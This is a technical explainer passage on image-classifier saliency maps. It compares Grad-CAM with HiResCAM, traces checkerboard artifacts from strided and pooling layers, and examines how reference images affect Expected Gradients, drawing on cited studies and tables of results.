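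The formula depends only on the brightness of the patch, not on whether the cell is in the connected half. Zeroing half of the linear weights shrinks the typical size of Grad-CAM's weights by a factor of √2, but this affects the whole map equally, so rescaling for display removes the difference.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it describes an average over many random networks. In half of these networks, a given cell's sum is negative and the cell stays dark. Grad-CAM also discards all negative values, which makes a positive average easy to get. The theorem doesn't cover training, which makes the filters and the later weights depend on each other, so the experiment on the trained VGG was necessary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the single linear layer as the dominant design since ResNet, but ResNets average each feature map before the linear layer, which removes the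 error altogether, as explained below.

### HiResCAM and what it costs

HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) is the cell-by-cell remedy from the eight-pixel example. For a network with many feature maps, its formula is:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. A disconnected cell has a gradient of zero, so its product is also zero. HiResCAM was therefore certain to score 0.0 in the masked network.

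Draelos and Carin prove a stronger guarantee for networks with one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the gradients are the layer's weights, so HiResCAM's cells before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The guarantee doesn't extend to VGG, which has three fully connected layers. In VGG, HiResCAM correctly leaves disconnected cells blank, but the brightness of the others only approximates their contribution.

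The masked network also shows a drawback of HiResCAM, which blanks all nine disconnected rows of cells. After the enlargement, everything below pixel row 88 is zero. That is 61% of the picture, although only 24% cannot affect the score. The remaining 37%, from row 89 to row 170, can affect it through the receptive fields of cells higher up. If the upper animal's legs are in that band, a HiResCAM map suggests that they did not affect the score. They may have affected it, but the attribution for them would appear further up, where the connected cells are.

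HiResCAM's maps also tend to look worse, so anyone choosing between the methods by eye would often pick Grad-CAM, the less faithful one. Draelos and Carin asked crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of maps for photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes of objects. The network was a ResNet-34 whose pooling they had replaced with a fully connected layer, so HiResCAM's guarantee applied. For most classes, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For sofas, workers judged Grad-CAM's map more focused on the object in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%.

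Grad-CAM's averaging can also hide background that the network did use. In one example, the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" covers only the plant, while the HiResCAM map shows that the network also used other parts of the picture. In another, from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, Grad-CAM marks the heart and the body wall for two findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM marks the lungs.

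In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) defends the averaging on the grounds that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanish, while feature maps reliably keep the layout of the picture. A single weight per feature map preserves more of that layout, though it may misstate what each cell contributed. In Cai's tests with VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, Grad-CAM did slightly better than HiResCAM on one common measure, the drop in the network's confidence when it received only the highlighted parts of each picture. The average drop was 23% with Grad-CAM's maps and 25% with HiResCAM's.

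This isn't strong evidence for Grad-CAM, because its maps were larger and so left more of the picture visible. Cai points out that a fake method that highlights almost everything scores nearly perfectly on this measure. Noisy gradients also can't justify highlights in the dead zone, where the gradients are exactly zero.

### Slow uptake, and a misleading test

HiResCAM has not replaced Grad-CAM or even its less reliable variants, such as Eigen-CAM, which did worse than a flat map in the masked network. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists 174 citations for HiResCAM and 545 for Eigen-CAM.

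Some recent studies use HiResCAM. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) turned malware files into images and used saliency maps to mask the less important areas before retraining classifiers. HiResCAM's maps worked better for this than Grad-CAM's. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) used HiResCAM and Layer-CAM to check a seal detector on aerial photographs, choosing them because both show finer spatial detail. Layer-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside 125 of 132 boxes around seals, compared with 92 for HiResCAM.

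Layer-CAM's better result doesn't necessarily make it more faithful. It drops negative gradients, and Cai argues that such methods are good at finding the foreground whatever class is being explained. In Cai's example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, they highlight the animals even when the class is "orchid".

The same caution applies to the most favourable recent result for HiResCAM. *endoExplain* (2026) audited classifiers of colonoscopy images and counted how often a map's peak missed the annotated area. The odds of a miss were about 17 times lower for HiResCAM than for Grad-CAM, but they were 25 times lower for Eigen-CAM, which doesn't take the class into account. A method can evidently locate the object well without reflecting how the network reached its decision. The results also depended heavily on the trained version of the network. HiResCAM's miss rate ranged from 0% to 94.7%, and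 Grad-CAM's from 6.6% to 97.4%.

### Why the averaging error disappears in ResNets

A ResNet ends in global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to the average of its cells, followed by one linear layer. With $w^c_k$ as the linear layer's weight for feature map $k$ and class $c$, and $Z$ cells per feature map, the class score is

$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}+b^c$$

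The gradient is then $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell of feature map $k$. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Except for the ReLU and the constant $1/Z$, which rescaling removes, this is the formula for Class Activation Mapping, which works only on networks of this kind. The masking experiment would require changing the architecture here, because each feature map has one weight for all its cells and we can't set that weight to zero for only the lower rows. To disconnect the photographs in their ResNets, Rao and colleagues replaced the global pooling with separate pooling for each photograph, which brought Grad-CAM's error back.

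The equivalence holds only at the layer directly before the pooling. Cai points out that this usually isn't the last convolutional layer, because a normalisation layer and a ReLU typically come in between. The ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, so at the last convolutional layer the gradients differ from cell to cell and the two methods are no longer equivalent. In Cai's tests on ResNet-50, their scores at that layer differed slightly. A user who literally follows the common advice to "take the last convolutional layer" can therefore reintroduce an error that the architecture rules out at the layer directly before the pooling.

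Pooling probably also explains a recent result from malware classification. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found almost no difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on MobileNetV2 and attributed this to the network's small 7 × 7 grid. But the toy network's grid had only four cells, and the two methods still disagreed completely about the background, so a small grid isn't enough to make them agree. MobileNetV2 normally pools globally before its classifier, which would make the maps agree on a grid of any size.

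### Background that lights up anyway

Even on a ResNet, a highlight over background doesn't prove that the network used the background. The map correctly divides the score among the cells, but each cell has a receptive field much larger than the square it covers on the enlarged map. In ResNet-18, a last-layer cell's receptive field is 435 pixels across, almost twice the width of the picture. A cell over grass can therefore have a high value because it responds to the dog next to the grass. The network used that cell, but the enlarged map highlights the grass.

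Grad-CAM can also miss background that the network does use. In a second version of their grid test, Rao and colleagues kept the separate classifiers but let receptive fields reach across the borders between photographs, so pixels in a neighbouring photograph could affect the score. Gradient-based maps showed more of this influence when computed at layers closer to the input. At the last layer, the cells on the near side of a border already contain evidence from across it.

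How far a highlight can be from its evidence depends on how much of its receptive field a cell responds to in practice. Rao and colleagues saw signs that this area may be much smaller than the theoretical maximum. Smoothing a noisy pixel-level map of a VGG network was enough to concentrate the positive values around the object, which would be surprising if each cell responded evenly to most of the picture. If the area is that small, highlights would tend to stay near their evidence, though a shift of just one cell in a 7 × 7 grid is 32 pixels.

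A highlight on the grass may also be accurate, if the classifier has learned to rely on grass. On a ResNet, switching to HiResCAM can't show whether it has, because HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map at the layer before the pooling.

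## Dots and blocks left by the network's downsampling layers

A network shrinks the picture several times before classifying it, which can leave two kinds of regular pattern on a saliency map. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, often 7 × 7 cells for a picture 224 pixels wide, so its maps consist of soft dots and blocks about 32 pixels apart. Using a layer with a finer grid can shrink the blocks. Expected Gradients works on the pixels directly, but its gradients pass back through layers that treat neighbouring pixels unequally. This can leave a much finer lattice of dots, sometimes only two pixels apart, and removing it requires changing the gradient.

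### A small object on a 7 × 7 grid

A decisive region can be smaller than one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, which covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* includes a chest X-ray dataset with expert masks for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. At that image width, the masks cover 709 pixels on average, or 1.4% of the image. The standard deviation, 798 pixels, is larger than the average, so many masks are probably much smaller than average. The animals in the study's pet photographs cover 14,885 pixels on average, or about 15 cells.

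Suppose the object is a square covering 709 pixels, and a cell lights up only if part of the object lies inside it. If the object sits in the middle of a cell, only that cell lights up. If we move it 16 pixels right and 16 pixels down, it is centred where four cells meet, and all four light up equally. Bilinear interpolation makes a cell's value fall linearly from its centre to the centres of the neighbouring cells, 32 pixels away, so a single bright cell becomes a dot 64 pixels wide.

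| | Object in the middle of a cell | Object where four cells meet |
|---|---|---|
| Bright area, each cell's value copied to all its pixels | 1,024 pixels | 4,096 pixels |
| Bright area, bilinear | 4,096 pixels | 9,216 pixels |
| Area above half the maximum, bilinear | about 630 pixels | about 3,700 pixels |
| Share of the attribution on the object, copied | 69% | 17% |
| Share of the attribution on the object, bilinear | 43% | 17% |

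Moving the object by half a cell makes the area above half the maximum about six times larger. A 50-pixel object in the middle of a cell would produce exactly the same dot as a 709-pixel one. For objects smaller than a cell, the size of the dot therefore depends mostly on where the object lies on the grid. Even in the better position, more than half of the attribution falls on background.

Real maps are usually blurrier than this, because receptive fields overlap and several cells respond to the same object.

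### Smoother enlargement adds no detail

Copying each cell's value to all its pixels produces hard-edged squares that show the map's true resolution. Bilinear interpolation removes the hard edges, but the brightness halfway between a bright cell and a dark one still falls on the boundary between them, so the blocks often remain visible.

Bicubic interpolation gives rounder shapes but can add a dark ring around a dot. Its curve dips below zero before it levels off, so in PyTorch's version a lone cell with a value of 1 gets a surrounding ring that goes down to about −0.11. If the software then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the empty background rises to 10% brightness and the ring looks dark against it.

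The dots also move if the software places the centres of the outermost cells on the edges of the picture, as PyTorch does with the option `align_corners`. The seven centres are then 37 pixels apart instead of 32, and a highlight from a cell at the edge moves outwards by about 16 pixels, more than half the width of the pneumothorax square.

All of these versions contain the same 49 numbers, so a smoother map can look more precise without giving more information about where the evidence was.

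### Blocks that follow the grid cells

The clearest demonstration comes from vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them through an operation called attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, shows Grad-CAM maps for Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, three transformers that end in a 7 × 7 grid. It puts each original grid beside the bilinear map, and the edges of the visible blocks line up with the cell boundaries.

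Neither Swin-B's attention windows nor Grad-CAM's weighting formula seems to be responsible for the blocks. Swin-B restricts attention to square windows that shift from layer to layer, which could plausibly leave square marks. But PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S have no shifted windows, and their maps show blocks that are at least as strong. PVT-v2 is the better comparison because MaxViT-S also computes part of its attention inside local blocks. Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps differently from Grad-CAM and produces the same block structure on the same grid.

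The benchmark's gradient-based methods, including GradientSHAP, don't produce these blocks. On Swin-B they produce a finer texture that appears to follow the attention windows, although this is only a visual impression reported in the benchmark.

### A finer layer can help, up to a point

Since the last layer has the coarsest grid, an obvious remedy is to apply Grad-CAM to an earlier one. In *Malaria I*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried this with Grad-CAM++ on an EfficientNet-B0 that classifies images of single blood cells. The images are only 64 pixels wide, so the network's last layer has just a 2 × 2 grid.

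In a flat map, the share of attribution inside a box around the blood cell equals the share of the picture that the box covers. At the last layer, these two figures were 83.43% and 83.40%, so the map contained practically no information about the cell's position. At an earlier layer with a 4 × 4 grid, 88.3% of the attribution fell inside the box, compared with 83.5% expected by chance. This difference was highly significant across 326 correctly classified parasite pictures, and it held for each of the four parasite stages.

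Resolution was only part of the explanation. The block just before that one also has a 4 × 4 grid, but its maps weren't clearly better than chance, and neither were the maps from two even earlier blocks with finer grids. Apurba and colleagues conclude that a layer needs both a fine enough grid and filters that separate the classes well enough. This fits what Selvaraju and colleagues found when they applied Grad-CAM to earlier layers.

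The gain is also modest. The best layer beat chance by 4.9 percentage points, and even a perfect map could beat it by only about 17, because the box fills so much of the picture. Since the box surrounds the whole blood cell, a map could score perfectly without marking the parasite.

In networks that end in global average pooling, moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer can also bring back its averaging error. HiResCAM avoids that error, but if the layer's grid is finer than the last one, the gradients have passed back through at least one downsampling layer and can contain the same lattice that affects Expected Gradients.

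### How a stride leaves a lattice in the gradient

Consider a filter of width 3 that moves two pixels at a time along a row. Its weights are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and its outputs are

$$z_j=w_1x_{2j-1}+w_2x_{2j}+w_3x_{2j+1}$$

Every even-numbered pixel falls under one filter position and meets only the middle weight. Every odd-numbered pixel falls under two neighbouring positions and meets both outer weights. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to $z_j$, the pixels receive

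$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{2j}}=w_2\,g_j,\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{2j+1}}=w_3\,g_j+w_1\,g_{j+1}$$

If all the $g_j$ are 1, no part of the row matters more than another, but with the weights (1, 1, 1) the pixel gradients still alternate between 1 and 2. With the weights (1, 2, 1), they are 2 everywhere. The pattern disappears only if $w_2=w_1+w_3$.

In two dimensions, a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2 covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times, which gives a dot at every second pixel in each direction. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, point out that the backward pass through a strided layer is a transposed convolution. Image generators use this operation to enlarge pictures, and it is well known for leaving checkerboard patterns. Kinoshita and Kiya also give the general condition for avoiding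 the pattern, and $w_2=w_1+w_3$ is its simplest case. In practice, training doesn't produce filters that satisfy this condition exactly.

Downsampling can leave a pattern in the gradient even when filter positions don't overlap. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show this with a 2 × 2 filter and a stride of 2, so each pixel falls under exactly one filter position. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. On a uniform 16 × 16 image, three quarters of the pixels get a gradient of 1 and the rest get −1, in a pattern that repeats every two pixels.

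The extreme case is a filter one pixel wide with a stride of 2, as in the eight-pixel example. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) note in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such filters. The filters are on shortcut connections, which run parallel to a block's main layers. Three quarters of the positions get no gradient through the shortcut, but they can still get some through the main layers, so a real map usually has weaker values there instead of gaps.

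The 2023 paper also shows that the pattern doesn't depend on training. It reconstructs a picture from a network's feature maps by adjusting pixels along the gradient. With an untrained ResNet34, the strided filters added noise to the reconstruction. The paper shows this reconstruction beside one from an untrained copy that shrinks its feature maps by bilinear interpolation instead.

Each downsampling step can produce a lattice with its own spacing. For a ResNet50 and a picture 224 pixels wide, the spacings are:

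| Step | Grid before and after | Spacing in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 224 → 112 | 2 pixels |
| Max-pooling | 112 → 56 | 4 pixels |
| Second group of blocks | 56 → 28 | 8 pixels |
| Third group of blocks | 28 → 14 | 16 pixels |
| Fourth group of blocks | 14 → 7 | 32 pixels |

The coarsest lattice has the same spacing as Grad-CAM's grid, so we can't always tell the two patterns apart by spacing alone. The layers in between partly blur the coarser lattices before they reach the pixels.

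This blurring may be why the lattice is easier to see inside the network than at the input. Herdt and colleagues (2024) used DeepLIFT, a relative of Integrated Gradients, to compute maps for a ResNet34. They found a strong checkerboard in the maps of the hidden layers but described the maps of the input pixels as smooth. The first filters in a ResNet are also 7 pixels wide, so each pixel is multiplied by 9 to 16 weights per filter, a milder imbalance than 1 to 4. A pixel-level map from Expected Gradients can therefore look free of the lattice even though the network has many strided layers.

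### Max-pooling sends the gradient to one pixel

Max-pooling produces fine dots in a different way. Only the largest value in each small block affects the output. If a 2 × 2 block contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the 0.9 receives the whole gradient and the other three values receive zero. Average pooling would give each of the four a quarter. Max-pooling therefore leaves one dot per block, and the dot's position within the block depends on the picture.

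In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) examined such patterns using Fourier analysis, which splits each map into waves ranging from coarse to fine. Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from methods based on pixel gradients had more power in the fine waves than maps from methods that only alter the image and query the network.

They then followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50. The fine waves became much stronger at each max-pooling layer between groups of blocks, and the gradient had a visible checkerboard pattern after max-pooling. An untrained ResNet50 behaved similarly. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the fine waves were clearly weaker. A VGG16 gave similar results.

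This is good evidence that max-pooling adds fine detail unrelated to anything the network has learned. It is weaker evidence that the detail forms a regular lattice, because random speckle also strengthens the fine waves. The summary curve averages over all directions, which makes a lattice even harder to distinguish from speckle. The evidence for regularity comes from the visible checkerboards and the arithmetic of strides.

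### Would averaging over reference images remove the lattice?

Expected Gradients averages gradients over many blends of the input with reference images, so the dots might average out. Neither Muzellec and colleagues' main comparison nor Herdt and colleagues' 2024 tests cover the method, so the discussion below is based on reasoning from the formulas.

A strided filter applies the same weights at the same positions in every picture. In the example with a filter of width 3, the even-numbered pixels are multiplied by $w_2$ in every blend, and the odd-numbered ones by $w_1$ and $w_3$. Averaging changes the typical size of $g_j$ but not these weights. If the average $g_j$ is 1 everywhere and all the weights are 1, the pixel gradients still alternate between 1 and 2. More samples could make the lattice clearer by removing the random noise around it. Patterns from different filters may partly cancel,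 but averaging does not ensure that they do.

Max-pooling is different because the highest-valued pixel in a block, which receives all of the block's gradient, can change from one blend to the next. If each of the four pixels were highest equally often, each would get a quarter of the gradient, as with average pooling. But a pixel on a bright edge might be highest in 70 blends out of 100 and the other three in 10 each, which leaves a dot. Blends that are mostly the input also tend to have the same highest-valued pixels as the input. Captum's default of five samples can't be divided equally among four pixels.

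The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ doesn't remove the grid pattern either, because it depends on the pictures' colours and not on a pixel's position in the grid. The noise that some versions of GradientSHAP add may change more of the values that max pooling selects, but it doesn't change the stride.

Results from two related methods partly support this reasoning. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also average gradients, with SmoothGrad using many noisy copies of the picture. Muzellec and colleagues still improved the scores of both by filtering out high frequencies, so averaging had apparently not removed all of the unhelpful detail.

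A simple way to check a particular map is to shift the picture by one pixel, compute a new map and shift that map back. Dots that come from a stride of 2 should land on different parts of the object, while evidence from the object should mostly stay in place. Both maps need the same random draws and reference images, with the references shifted along with the picture, because otherwise sampling noise could look like movement.

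### Correcting the backward pass

In their 2024 paper, Herdt and colleagues tried three ways of removing the lattice at its source. The simplest changes only the gradient, not the network's predictions. At each strided layer except the first, it averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one cell along each axis. In their 2 × 2 example, this removes the pattern by giving every pixel the same value, (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

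The second option averages four shifted versions of the layer's input during the forward pass as well, which changes the predictions. The third replaces each strided layer with two ordinary convolutions, with a bilinear downsampling step between them, that are trained to match the original layer's output.

Herdt and colleagues measured roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. They also used two common tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked parts of a picture first and tracks the network's confidence, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts with a blurred picture and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so a higher score is better.

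| Change | Reduction in roughness | ResNet34 accuracy | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.3% | – | – |
| Averaged backward pass | 12.2% | 73.3% | 0.8% higher | 16.2% higher (worse) |
| Averaged forward pass | 15.7% | 53.3% | 7.0% lower (worse) | 44.2% higher (worse) |
| Trained replacement layers | 8.6% | 73.1% | 2.1% higher | 11.8% higher (worse) |

The roughness figures are for Integrated Gradients, averaged over four networks. The insertion and deletion figures are for DeepLIFT in the hidden layers of three networks trained on ImageNet. The reductions in roughness look small partly because total variation also counts real edges.

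All three changes made the deletion score worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network does depend more on some positions than on others, while the replacement layers spread this dependence more evenly. If so, the lattice is accurate in a narrow sense, because changing a pixel that the strides weight more heavily does affect the score more. But the lattice reflects the layout of the layers and would appear whatever the picture showed. Removing it makes sense for finding out which object mattered, but not for finding out which single pixels could change the score, for example when looking for weak points to attack.

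The correction can also reveal real detail. For a network that marks tumours in tissue scans, the last layer's map highlighted the whole tumour. In the first group of blocks, a checkerboard covered the original network's map, while the version with replacement layers highlighted individual cell nuclei. Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the averaged backward pass first, since it needs no training, and adding replacement layers only if the hidden-layer maps prove useful. Strictly, a map made with replacement layers explains the modified network, although the two networks make similar predictions.

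### Filtering out fine detail

Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, is a low-pass filter that removes frequencies in the gradient above a cut-off. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and method, picking the one with the highest insertion score minus deletion score on 1,280 images, and then test it on other images.

On a ResNet50, this combined score rose from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM scored 0.31 without filtering. Other measures improved less or got slightly worse. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between attributions and the effect of removing random sets of pixels fell from 0.39 to 0.38, and the maps became slightly less stable under small changes to the picture. The filter is tuned to the combined score, so that score was the most likely to improve.

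Muzellec and colleagues also checked whether the removed waves carried useful information. They used the gradient to predict how the network's output would respond to small changes in the picture, and predictions from the filtered gradient were almost as accurate as those from the original. This suggests the fine waves contribute little to the network's response to the kind of changes they tested. The test doesn't show whether the same is true for a change confined to a few pixels, such as the appearance of a hairline fracture.

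The filter removes real thin lines as well as lattices. In one example from Muzellec and colleagues, the best cut-off was 10 waves across the picture, which removes anything that repeats more often than every 22 pixels. This includes the lattices with spacings of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels and any real detail on the same scale. At a cut-off of 5, they found the map too diffuse to interpret easily. Heavy filtering therefore gives a gradient map some of the blur of Grad-CAM, and could turn a thin catheter on an X-ray into a broad smudge.

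### Training networks with smoother gradients

Another option is to build the smoothing into the network before training. Kinoshita and Kiya put a fixed layer that averages each 2 × 2 neighbourhood in front of every strided convolution. In one dimension, averaging two neighbours and then applying the weights (1, 1) has the same effect as applying weights proportional to (1, 2, 1), which satisfy the condition for an even gradient. In their test of a single layer, the checkerboard disappeared.

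The smoothing also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-18 went from 81.2% to 86.2% and a ResNet-101 from 85.2% to 86.3%. Kinoshita and Kiya trained without the usual random changes to the images, so the gain might be smaller under standard training. Still, the result suggests that a network can classify just as well without the lattice. The result doesn't cover max-pooling, and they didn't test saliency maps.

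Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps for stability and concentration, not for regular patterns. They combined adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, with a layer that blurs the feature maps after the first block. On ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training, and 66.6% with adversarial training and blurring. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy by ten points, and adding the blurring lowered it no further.

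The added blurring helped Integrated Gradients only slightly. One measure tracks how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's output, with lower values being better. On CIFAR-10 it was 4.25 after ordinary training, 4.48 after adversarial training, and 4.36 after adversarial training with the blurring. The blurring therefore reversed about half of the increase from adversarial training, but the ordinary network still had the most stable maps by this measure. Adversarial training also made the maps more concentrated on a few pixels, and the blurring largely preserved that.

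Neither training method can clean up the maps of a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different classifier, which may rely on different evidence.

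## How reference images shape Expected Gradients maps

Dots and blocks come from the network's layers, but Expected Gradients maps also depend on the reference images, which the user chooses.

### From black pixels to typical pixels

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee illustrate the blind spot of a black reference with a photograph that the network Inception V4 correctly labelled "killer whale". The Integrated Gradients map leaves out the black parts of the whale. A reference of any other single colour has the same blind spot for that colour.

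The colour the method ignores isn't always the one a user expects. Software often shifts pixel values so that the training set averages zero. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) point out in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* that an array of zeros then represents the average colour rather than black. The method therefore ignores a shade of grey instead.

Expected Gradients averages over many references, usually training images. The effect is easiest to see for a linear score, where pixel $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$. The gradient is then $w_i$ for every blend, and the formula becomes

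$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average brightness of the references at that pixel. Suppose the network rewards darkness there, with a weight of −2, and the references average 0.45. A black pixel receives −2 × (0 − 0.45) = 0.9. With a black reference it would receive 0.

For a linear score, Expected Gradients gives exactly the same map as Integrated Gradients with the average of the reference images as its only reference. For ImageNet, this average is a uniform grey image, as Sarpong and Commey note, so a pixel with a brightness of 0.45 gets no credit, whatever its weight. Chest X-rays show the body in roughly the same position, so their average is more like a blurred chest. A lung of typical darkness would get little credit, even if the network relies on it to conclude that the patient is healthy.

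Real networks aren't linear, and there the averaging does more. Suppose the score is 1 for a mid-grey pixel and falls in a straight line to 0 at both black and white. The input is mid-grey, 0.5. Integrated Gradients with a grey reference gives it 0. Expected Gradients with one black and one white reference gives it

$$\frac{(0.5-0)\times 2+(0.5-1)\times(-2)}{2}=1$$

The references have the same average as before, but neither is grey, so the pixel gets full credit. The blind spot is therefore worst where most references nearly match the input's colour, such as the white background in a collection of product photographs.

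### Why unusual backgrounds get credit

A large difference from the references can also make up for a small gradient. Take two pixels in a linear network, with references that average 0.45 at both:

| | Weight | Brightness | Difference from the references | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object pixel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Background pixel (snow) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

The network reacts ten times as strongly to the object pixel, but the snow gets slightly more credit. This is correct by the method's own standard, because the snow contributed more to the gap in scores. But it will probably mislead a reader who wants to know what the network responds to.

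Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, report that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. Their evidence is example maps for a ResNet-34, where Expected Gradients marks large areas around the object, while their own method mostly marks the object. They didn't use object masks or measure how much attribution fell on the background, so the maps don't show whether the network used the background.

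Their numbers come from insertion and deletion tests on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with 20 references per picture:

| | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. Expected Gradients beat the method it is based on across all four scores. Local Path Integration did better still, though the differences in deletion scores were tiny. These results could mean that Expected Gradients gives the background too much credit, but they could also mean that it ranks the object's own pixels badly.

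Local Path Integration changes only the choice of references. It sorts the training images into a few groups by the network's outputs, nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, and draws references from the input's own group. If that group contains many dogs on grass, grass differs less from the references and gets less credit. Features the dogs share also get less credit, even if the network relies on them heavily.

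*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite for tissue scans. It argues that references of the same class as the input make a map worse at separating the classes, so it uses patches from tumour-free slides as references when explaining tumour slides. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because comparing an image with similar ones can show what is special about it, while comparing it with healthy tissue can show what makes it look like a tumour.

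### How much the choice of reference matters

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several references on Inception V4. Each has a predictable side effect:

| Reference | Side effect |
|---|---|
| One colour | No credit for pixels of that colour |
| Each pixel at the opposite end of its range | Never matches the input, but contains a lot of information about it |
| Blurred copy of the input | Little credit for smooth areas, more for edges and texture |
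| Random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise get no credit |
| Many training images | No fixed blind colour, but needs more samples |

Training images, a blurred copy of the input and noise centred on the input all produced maps that looked reasonable for four example photographs. The references were then tested on 1,000 correctly classified pictures by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and tracking the class score. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when pixels were deleted by blurring.

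A second test deleted a box around each map's centre of mass. All the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of pure noise. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this is because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

They also warn against choosing a reference image because its map looks convincing. They trained a network on handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct label. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, and removing that patch confirmed that the network relied on it. A smoothed edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the digits and looked more convincing.

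Schut and colleagues tested five reference images on a ResNet50 with Integrated Gradients and their own method, but not with Expected Gradients. The five maps for a photograph of a toucan looked different, even though the network gave every reference image a toucan probability below 0.5%.

They then ran deletion tests on about 1,000 pictures, replacing the deleted pixels with those of each reference in turn. The scores for Integrated Gradients were as follows, with lower values being better:

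| Reference used for the map | Deleted to black | To white | To average colour | To noise | To blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **0.031** | 0.080 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| White | 0.089 | **0.028** | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Average colour | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.092 |
| Noise | 0.050 | **0.028** | **0.049** | **0.009** | 0.076 |
| Blur | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.039 | **0.071** |

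The black reference beat the white one by almost three to one when the test replaced deleted pixels with black, and lost by almost as much when it replaced them with white. The reference that matched the test's replacement generally scored best, though noise won in the average-colour column and tied in the white one. With the paper's own method, which switches groups of pixels from the reference to the input in random order, the matching reference won in every column. A good deletion score can therefore mean little more than that the map and the test used the same replacement for missing pixels.

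*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also measured how the reference affects Integrated Gradients, using 500 ImageNet samples and a ResNet18. It reported DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion results, where higher is better. Changing only the reference nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with zeros to 0.304 with a blurred copy. An average colour scored 0.272.

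### Ghosts of reference images and sampling noise

With a single sample, an Expected Gradients map is the difference between the input photograph and a reference photograph, multiplied pixel by pixel by a gradient. If the input shows a dog and the reference shows a lorry, that difference includes the lorry's edges, so the lorry's outline could appear on the map explaining the dog's classification.

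With $k$ samples, each reference contributes only $1/k$ of the map. The random error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, because the leftovers of different references partly cancel:

| Samples | Share of each reference image | Random error compared with one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Captum's default) | 20% | 45% |
| 20 (Yang and colleagues) | 5% | 22% |
| 50 (innsight's default) | 2% | 14% |
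| 200 (default in the SHAP library) | 0.5% | 7% |
| 500 (Sturmfels and colleagues) | 0.2% | 4% |

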